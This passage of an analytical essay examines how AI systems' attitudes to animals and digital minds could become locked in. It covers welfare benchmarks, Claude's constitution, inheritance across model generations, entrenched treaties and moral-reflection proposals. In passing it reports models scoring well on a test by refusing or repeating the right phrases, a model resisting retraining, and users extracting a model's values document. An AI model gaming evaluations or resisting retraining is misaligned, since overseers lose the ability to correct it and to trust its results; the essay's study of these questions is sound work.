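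The test had weaknesses, according to Faunalytics. Some questions made it obvious that someone was evaluating the model, and a model could score well by refusing to help or by repeating the right phrases. A successor called ANIMA has 26 questions but marks each answer on 13 criteria, such as whether the model considers the animals' interests, accounts for their number and offers a less harmful alternative. Some of its questions never raise animal welfare directly, such as a request for help with a business proposal for a cricket protein bar. Many models did worse in languages other than English and when an animal's interests conflicted with a cultural or religious practice.

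*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models could recognize speciesist statements, which treat a being as less important because of its species, and whether they judged them morally wrong. On average, models recognized 86 per cent of the statements, but even the model most likely to condemn them called only 53 per cent wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, recognized 92 per cent and condemned 31 per cent. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model trained on some philosophy and much more text that treats animals as food. The pattern may also reflect neutrality that a developer wanted. A low rate of condemnation therefore doesn't show which stage of training produced the attitude.

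These tests grade what models write. *MANTA* (2026), another successor, adds pressure: it starts with an everyday request, then raises animal welfare and argues against it for three more turns. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) instead measures what models do when they can spend a customer's money. A customer asks for an exciting day out without mentioning animals, and the model searches a catalogue and buys a ticket. The best match for the request always exploits animals, such as a bullfight in Seville or an elephant ride in Thailand. Picking at random would avoid such options 65 per cent of the time. None of the ten models did better than that, and nine did significantly worse.

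This shows that any concern for animals these models express in writing had little influence when a purchase fitted the request. It doesn't show hostility to bulls, since many human travel agents would have booked the same tickets. Results also varied widely between models from the same company. In the *TAC Evaluation Report*, which covers the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided animal fighting in 75 per cent of its bookings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Opus 4.6 never avoided shows with captive animals.

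There is less evidence on attitudes to digital minds than on attitudes to animals. MORU tests moral reasoning about humans, aliens and digital minds. Models ranked in much the same order on MORU as on ANIMA, so concern for different kinds of being may be partly a single trait. If so, an AI system that learned to disregard the interests of hens might also disregard those of other AI systems. However, the same groups designed both tests, so the similar rankings could partly reflect those groups' idea of a good answer.

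### One line in Claude's constitution

Claude Opus 4.5 did worst when ANIMA's makers first compared leading models, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did best. The makers believe an explicit instruction about animals in Claude's new constitution explains the improvement, and several participants in the debate week took the result as a sign that one line can make a large difference. If it can, that matters for lock-in, because a single line is easy to add, delete or forget.

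The evidence for the claim is weak because much more than one line changed. Hills reports that the new constitution runs to about 80 pages and replaced a short list of rules. Opus 4.6 was also a new model. Anthropic (2026) describes the model's strengths in software engineering, long documents and office work, and any of the training behind these could have affected how it answers questions about animals.

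The line may not have been new. In late 2025, users extracted from Opus 4.5 a long description of its intended values, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on such a document. The extracted text appears to have included the same words about animals and sentient beings. If so, Opus 4.5, the worst-scoring model, had also been trained on the line, and the improvement must have come from something else, such as heavier training on the document.

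The scores also warrant caution because, with 26 questions, raising one answer from the lowest to the highest mark increases the average by almost four points. Faunalytics' article also names two different models as the worst, Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, presumably because it draws on different comparisons.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence that a little text can matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on invented documents that showed concern for animals and another on documents about urban density. After both copies received the same further training, the first scored 55.7 per cent on the animal benchmark and the second 44.8 per cent. The first also showed more compassion towards humans. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh helped to develop both the benchmark and the documents, so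 the model may have learned what scores well on the test. Such training does not always work. When other researchers trained a smaller Llama model on passages that favoured animals, its score often fell.

Anthropic could convincingly test the constitution's effect by training two copies of Claude on versions that differ only in the line about sentient beings. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

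Low public attention has probably made this kind of influence easier. Faunalytics' article says that a few committed researchers at each company would be enough to improve a model's treatment of animals, and that some employees named the lack of benchmarks as the main obstacle. This is quiet politics in favor of animals, but a livestock association could use the same route once it noticed that AI systems were advising its customers.

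### Whether later systems would inherit these attitudes

An attitude in today's models matters for lock-in only if it reaches the systems that eventually hold power. Copying is one way it could reach them. OpenAI has placed its specification in the public domain to encourage wide use, and a developer who adopts the whole text also adopts its omissions. The specification requires each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore "any previous, later, or alternative versions". A government that kept one model in charge for centuries, as in the plans for AGI-enforced constitutions, would also keep that model's rules.

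Models also help make their successors by writing training data and rating answers. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* argues that if AI systems took over the design of better AI systems, later systems would reflect the character of earlier ones, and that the start of this process might be the last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future.

In a simple model, each generation of AI systems takes a share *w* of its attitude from the previous generation and the rest from new human writing. After *n* generations, the first generation's direct influence is *w* to the power of *n*. If *w* is 90 per cent, that influence falls to 35 per cent after ten generations and to half a per cent after fifty. Attitudes would then follow whatever people were writing at the time. They would stay fixed only if *w* were close to 100 per cent, or if people took their own views from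 AI systems, so that the new human writing was no longer independent.

Some attitudes survive further training, as in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, and researchers have seen a model resist retraining in a setting that concerned animal welfare. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 endorsed its constitution about as much as other recent Claude models did. Its view of its own moral status was less stable, and its estimate of the probability that it has such status fell to between 15 and 35 per cent when it read Anthropic's internal documents and a draft of the company's report on it. A company can apparently shift what its models conclude about themselves by choosing what they read. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* argues that current training methods compress and distort the lessons they are meant to teach, so what passes from one generation to the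 next may also differ from what anyone wrote.

Vaintrob and West consider the case for persistence fragile. Future developers may train AI by methods unrelated to constitutions or today's benchmarks. Customers may also dislike a model that refuses to explain how to cook veal, so a company could remove the model's concern for animals to please them. Competition may also matter more than values. Farmers who care about animals struggle to run cruelty-free farms today because their rivals can sell for less, and AI systems that gave up some efficiency to protect animals might lose to competitors in the same way.

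The record so far suggests that AI systems' attitudes to non-humans change quickly. Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 within about three months. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized only 47 per cent of the speciesist statements, far fewer than earlier models, and probably nobody at the company intended that. OpenAI's specification once had the model deny being conscious but later had it express uncertainty, a change that Diacoumis welcomed in a forum post. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the specification between September 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those updates mention neither animals nor consciousness, so frequent revision does not mean that anyone reconsiders these subjects.

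Vaintrob and West mainly discuss whether advocates can add a lasting concern for animals. Their argument is much less reassuring about indifference, because commercial pressure and competition would erode an added concern but could recreate indifference in every generation of AI systems. A developer who started again with entirely new methods would still have customers who wanted cheap sheds and didn't ask about hens. Indifference could therefore last as long as people found it convenient, without being inherited or entrenched. If farming lost its economic purpose, as Vaintrob and West expect, the pressure towards indifference to hens would weaken.

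Commercial pressure could grow for digital minds, since a business that relies on AI workers has a reason to prefer ones that never mention their own welfare. Sellers of AI companions may want the opposite, because a companion that seems to have feelings is probably easier to love. Competition could therefore produce some systems that deny having experiences and others that claim to have them, regardless of whether they do.

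## Whether an incidental lock-in could be undone

An incidental lock-in ought to be easier to reverse than a deliberate one, whose founders want it to last. On this view, an incidental lock-in would last only until somebody noticed it, because nobody is committed to keeping it. For example, the negotiators of the hypothetical treaty against coups never meant to settle the status of pigs. If someone showed them that the property clause had done so, they would have little reason to refuse a correction.

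An incidental lock-in would probably be easy to undo at first, but it becomes harder every year because people come to depend on rules that nobody intended. MacAskill fears that decision-makers will get used to wholly owning AI systems and won't want to give up the benefits. The exclusion of rats and mice from the Animal Welfare Act began as a convenience for regulators, but laboratories fought to keep it. Similarly, researchers have recommended better methods than plurality voting for decades, but hardly any major institution has adopted them. MacAskill's explanation is that a new method would change who holds power. Giving digital minds the vote would shift power far more than a new voting method would.

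Suppose a repair costs 10 in the first year and the cost grows by 10 per cent a year as businesses build on the omission. If the people who want the repair would pay up to 50, the cost stays within their limit for about 17 years. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone notices the problem, the chance that it is noticed in time is 58 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each year, that falls to 16 per cent. Low salience therefore does much of its damage by delaying the repair until it costs too much. Pigs can't raise the alarm themselves, and MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights.

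### Changing entrenched law in small steps

Even after people notice an incidental lock-in, they may be able to correct only a little of it at a time. Entrenched law is hard to change, and the legal scholar Michael Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment also makes the changes that do pass smaller.

Gilbert's example concerns tax rates, but it applies equally well to space for hens. Suppose three countries have signed a treaty that requires 500 square centimetres for each laying hen. Years later, they would prefer 600, 900 and 1,500. They could move to 900 by majority vote. If amendments require unanimity, the first country has to agree, and it will accept only a figure closer to 600 than the current 500, which means one below 700. If all three countries' preferences keep rising, the treaty will change repeatedly without catching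 up. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because the law is as unstable as ordinary law but less popular.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Gilbert and a co-author found 37 cases in which rival proposals appeared on the same American ballot and one was clearly closer to existing law. The closer proposal won more votes in 24 of them, and chance alone would produce 24 or more about one time in twenty. A better test would require knowing which bolder laws could have passed, and legislatures seldom vote on those.

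Gilbert also treats a powerful interest group as something like an extra chamber of the legislature. For instance, politicians may refuse to change Social Security without the approval of AARP, the lobby for older Americans. An industry that grew up around an accidental rule could gain the same kind of veto over changes to that rule.

Larger changes are possible if opinion shifts suddenly or if judges reinterpret the text, which takes only a majority of the court. Using an AI judge that enforcers regularly restore to its original state would prevent such reinterpretation.

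Small steps alone don't amount to lock-in, because a treaty that added 50 square centimetres every decade would give each hen more than 5,000 within a thousand years. Lock-in becomes a danger when a party with a veto stops changing its preference. If the first country's leaders never die, or design successors who agree with them, its preference stays at 600 and the treaty never reaches 700, whatever the other two countries come to think.

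### Lock-in escape velocity

There may be less time to undo an incidental lock-in than there seems to be. MacAskill describes how a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Each method only has to last until they find the next one, so the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

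Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the risk of losing power stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages and will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk halves at every stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance that it never falls is about 81 per cent. Even at a constant 10 per cent risk, the government has a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty stages, which add up to more than ten million years if each is twice as long as the one before.

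Finnveden and colleagues point out that founders who stabilize in stages can spread out the effort and put off deciding what to preserve. They might reflect for hundreds of years while slowly becoming more certain of their values.

This delay gives advocates for animals more time to make their case. It also means there may be no single moment when values become locked in, so advocates can't count on a final treaty conference where they could object. A government still undecided about its highest ideals may already have settled questions of ownership without much thought.

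MacAskill thinks the process could have begun as early as the eighteenth century. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognizable form for about 250 years. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, the founders would have influenced the very long-term future. Their constitution doesn't mention animals, but since 1791 it has required the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, including herds of cattle. Permanent institutions based on that text would probably inherit the compensation rule.

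### Societies that cannot change and societies that do not

In two hypothetical countries, owners may do as they like with their AI systems. In the first, a majority votes to free the systems, but the machines that enforce the constitution ignore the vote. In the second, parliament could free them at any time but never does. Both countries could count as locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how likely change is. But a good argument for freeing the systems might still change the law in the second country, whereas people in the first needed to hear it before they handed enforcement to the machines.

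Accidents can produce either kind of country. The treaty against coups could produce the first. The hypothetical companies that copied one another's scripts, until nobody treated AI feelings as an open question, would produce the second, where no law stops anyone from reopening the question.

Some cases fall in between. MacAskill imagines a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that wish. Nothing outside the person prevents a change of mind, but wanting to keep the wish makes that less likely. A dictator is free to reflect on the treatment of animals, but need never listen to anyone who disagrees. A right to amend the rules is of little use in such cases unless people also keep hearing reasons to use it.

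### Four remedies

Drafters who want to avoid an accidental freeze have four main options. The table applies them to the treaty against coups.

| Remedy | Possible clause | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Name animals and digital minds** | An exemption for laws about them, or a list of protections | Omits beings that nobody thought of; a list may fix today's opinions |
| **Use broad wording** | Protection for "all sentient beings" | Enforcers decide who is sentient and how much each being counts |
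| **Make the commitment expire** | The property clause lapses after 20 years unless both parliaments renew it | Good protections can lapse too; renewal may become routine |
| **Protect a process of moral reflection** | An assembly may revise any clause that affects non-humans | The process may exclude those it affects, or give its organizers too much power |

The case for broad wording is that leaving a group out also affects how it is treated. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that no way of aligning AI is neutral, because a system trained to avoid racism but not to consider animals has in effect learned that it can ignore them. A broad term like "sentient beings" would cover crabs or AI systems as soon as the evidence supported their sentience, without an amendment.

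But someone has to decide which beings the phrase covers. If the enforcers consult a restored copy of the original AGI, and the founders believed that fish feel nothing, fish may be excluded forever. The founders could prevent this by telling the AGI to follow the best evidence on sentience instead of their own list.

Broad wording also leaves open how much each being counts, as Claude's constitution does. According to *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, people who talk about aligning AI with animal welfare may mean anything from "not speciesist" to "wants to end factory farming". Some philosophers think a system with goals but no feelings could still matter morally, and the word "sentient" would exclude such a system.

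Expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, and MacAskill includes the rights of AI systems among these. The expiry date could depend on the amount of computation done instead of the number of years. If AI systems did a century's worth of thinking every year, they would do 2,000 years' worth in a 20-year term.

An expiry date also reduces the problem that Gilbert identifies, because the old rule no longer applies if talks fail. Suppose the hen treaty would lapse without a new agreement, leaving no minimum. The country that wants 600 square centimetres would then accept anything below 1,200 to avoid losing the rule, so the three could agree on 900. But expiry makes larger changes possible in both directions, because a country that wanted no minimum could let the treaty lapse.

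Expiry dates on laws offer little protection against lock-in escape velocity. Leaders who can extend 10 years in power to 20 can also get the laws that suit them renewed. Even without such leaders, the people who review a rule on AI ownership may have owned AI systems all their lives, which could make them less likely to question it.

### How protecting animals could backfire

Campaigners could try to prevent an incidental lock-in by writing their own views on animals into a permanent treaty, but that would be a deliberate lock-in. It may be better than a treaty that ignores animals, but it would also preserve any mistakes in those views. MacAskill suggests that a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to preserve itself than a somewhat mistaken method of moral reasoning, which might correct itself.

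West gives an example in a comment on *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), which West wrote with Vaintrob. The *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth* gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. West says this could reasonably be considered friendly to animals, but guesses that locking it in would be bad because it could prevent people from modifying farmed animals to feel less pain.

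The declaration dates from April 2010, and campaigners have continued to ask the United Nations to adopt it, according to the Global Alliance for the Rights of Nature (GARN) page *Universal Declaration for the Rights of Mother Earth* (2010). Bolivia's *Law 71* (2010) put a similar limit on genetic modification into national law.

Other readings besides West's are possible. The declaration forbids only harmful modifications, so a court might allow an edit that reduced pain and left the animal healthy. But pain warns animals of injury, and a strict judge could decide that reducing it threatens their healthy functioning.

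Other articles might do more to preserve suffering in the wild. One gives all beings a right to continue their vital cycles "free from human disruptions", which could rule out treating wild animals for parasites. The right to live free from cruelty covers only cruelty by humans, so it would not help a starving deer. Where rights conflict, the declaration requires a solution that maintains the balance and health of Mother Earth, which seems to put ecosystems before individual animals.

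The declaration is unclear about digital minds. It forbids discrimination between organic and inorganic beings, but its definition of "being" mentions only natural entities. However, it allows people to recognize further rights later.

A permanent instruction to reduce the suffering of farmed animals could also backfire if enforcers decided that they needed farms in order to carry it out. Even if an AI system capable of enforcing a treaty understood what the drafters meant, that would not help if the drafters were mistaken. If they sincerely thought that farming was acceptable with larger pens, the system would protect farming.

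Some clauses carry much less of this risk. A minimum amount of space for hens doesn't require anyone to keep hens, and later governments can raise it. A ban on genetic modification, however, rules out a method that might turn out to be humane. An exemption for laws about animals is safer still, because it doesn't fix any view of how people should treat animals. But the exemption must itself be permanent, or a later conference could remove it, and it protects no animals until a parliament uses it.

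### Who takes part in the reflection

Finnveden and colleagues favour a protected process of moral reflection, which is meant to avoid locking in today's opinions. The founders of such a process would still have to choose whose reflection counts.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2004. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it, a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to deliberate. Animals and digital minds would count only as far as those idealized humans cared about them.

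Supporters can answer that if people ought to care about animals, then wiser people will. The philosopher Adrià Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, responds with cases in which people are left out instead. The superintelligence might consider only what men would want after ideal reflection, or only what the chief executive of the company that built it would want. The men or the executive might decide to treat everyone else fairly, but nobody would think it reasonable to make everyone else take that chance.

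Moret thinks non-humans have a worse chance. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will accept for a small benefit. If only humans take part in the process, they might also decide to spread wildlife to other planets because they find nature beautiful, and the animals there might suffer as much as wild animals do on Earth.

The comparison with men is a good reply to anyone who assumes that reflection will protect animals, but it is less useful for designing the process. Unlike women, hens can't join it and argue for themselves, so a person or an AI system would have to estimate what is good for them, and would gain a great deal of influence by doing so. Digital minds might be able to take part directly, but anyone who could easily copy them could then add large numbers of supporters.

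There is also a practical argument for a human-only process, because humans, unlike hens, can block a plan that excludes them. This explains why negotiators might leave hens out but doesn't justify doing so. Moret accepts that other considerations could outweigh the case for including non-humans, and is unsure which proposal would be best to attempt in practice.

Some people trust coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to deal with wild-animal suffering. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* responds that CEV will almost certainly never happen. If so, a promise of ideal reflection later is a poor reason to leave animals out of a treaty now.

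### Hanson's objection to central control

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from extinction and then spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that this would require something like a world government. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. He adds that people would get used to discussing rather than acting, and that the discussion might never end if a small group could veto ending it.

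For animals, this would mean that the rules in force during the discussion became permanent, like the invented cage size whose review never happened. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on material progress could weaken people's capacity for moral progress. A pause that stopped research on cultivated meat, or on how fish feel pain, could remove some of the reasons most likely to change people's minds.

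In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson extends the objection to any central power strong enough to promote reflection or to stop some values from outcompeting others, because such a power could freeze values itself. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates how dangerous those institutions would be. Competition may also make values converge eventually, but Hanson guesses that central regulation would do so much faster.

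Hanson also doubts that values are as easy to freeze as MacAskill believes. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their founders indefinitely, yet their values often change. If that remained true after AGI, accidental attitudes to animals might fade without anyone correcting them. But AGI might let an institution restore its founders from a stored copy and ask them whether its values have drifted, which no city has ever been able to do.

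The objection is strongest against a worldwide assembly with the power to stop other changes while it deliberates. It has little force against an exemption for animals in a treaty that states are going to sign anyway, because the exemption takes power away from the enforcers. Each parliament could then try its own rules and learn from the others. Competition might still push parliaments towards cheap meat and obedient AI workers, and better rules elsewhere would not protect a pig in the country with the worst ones.
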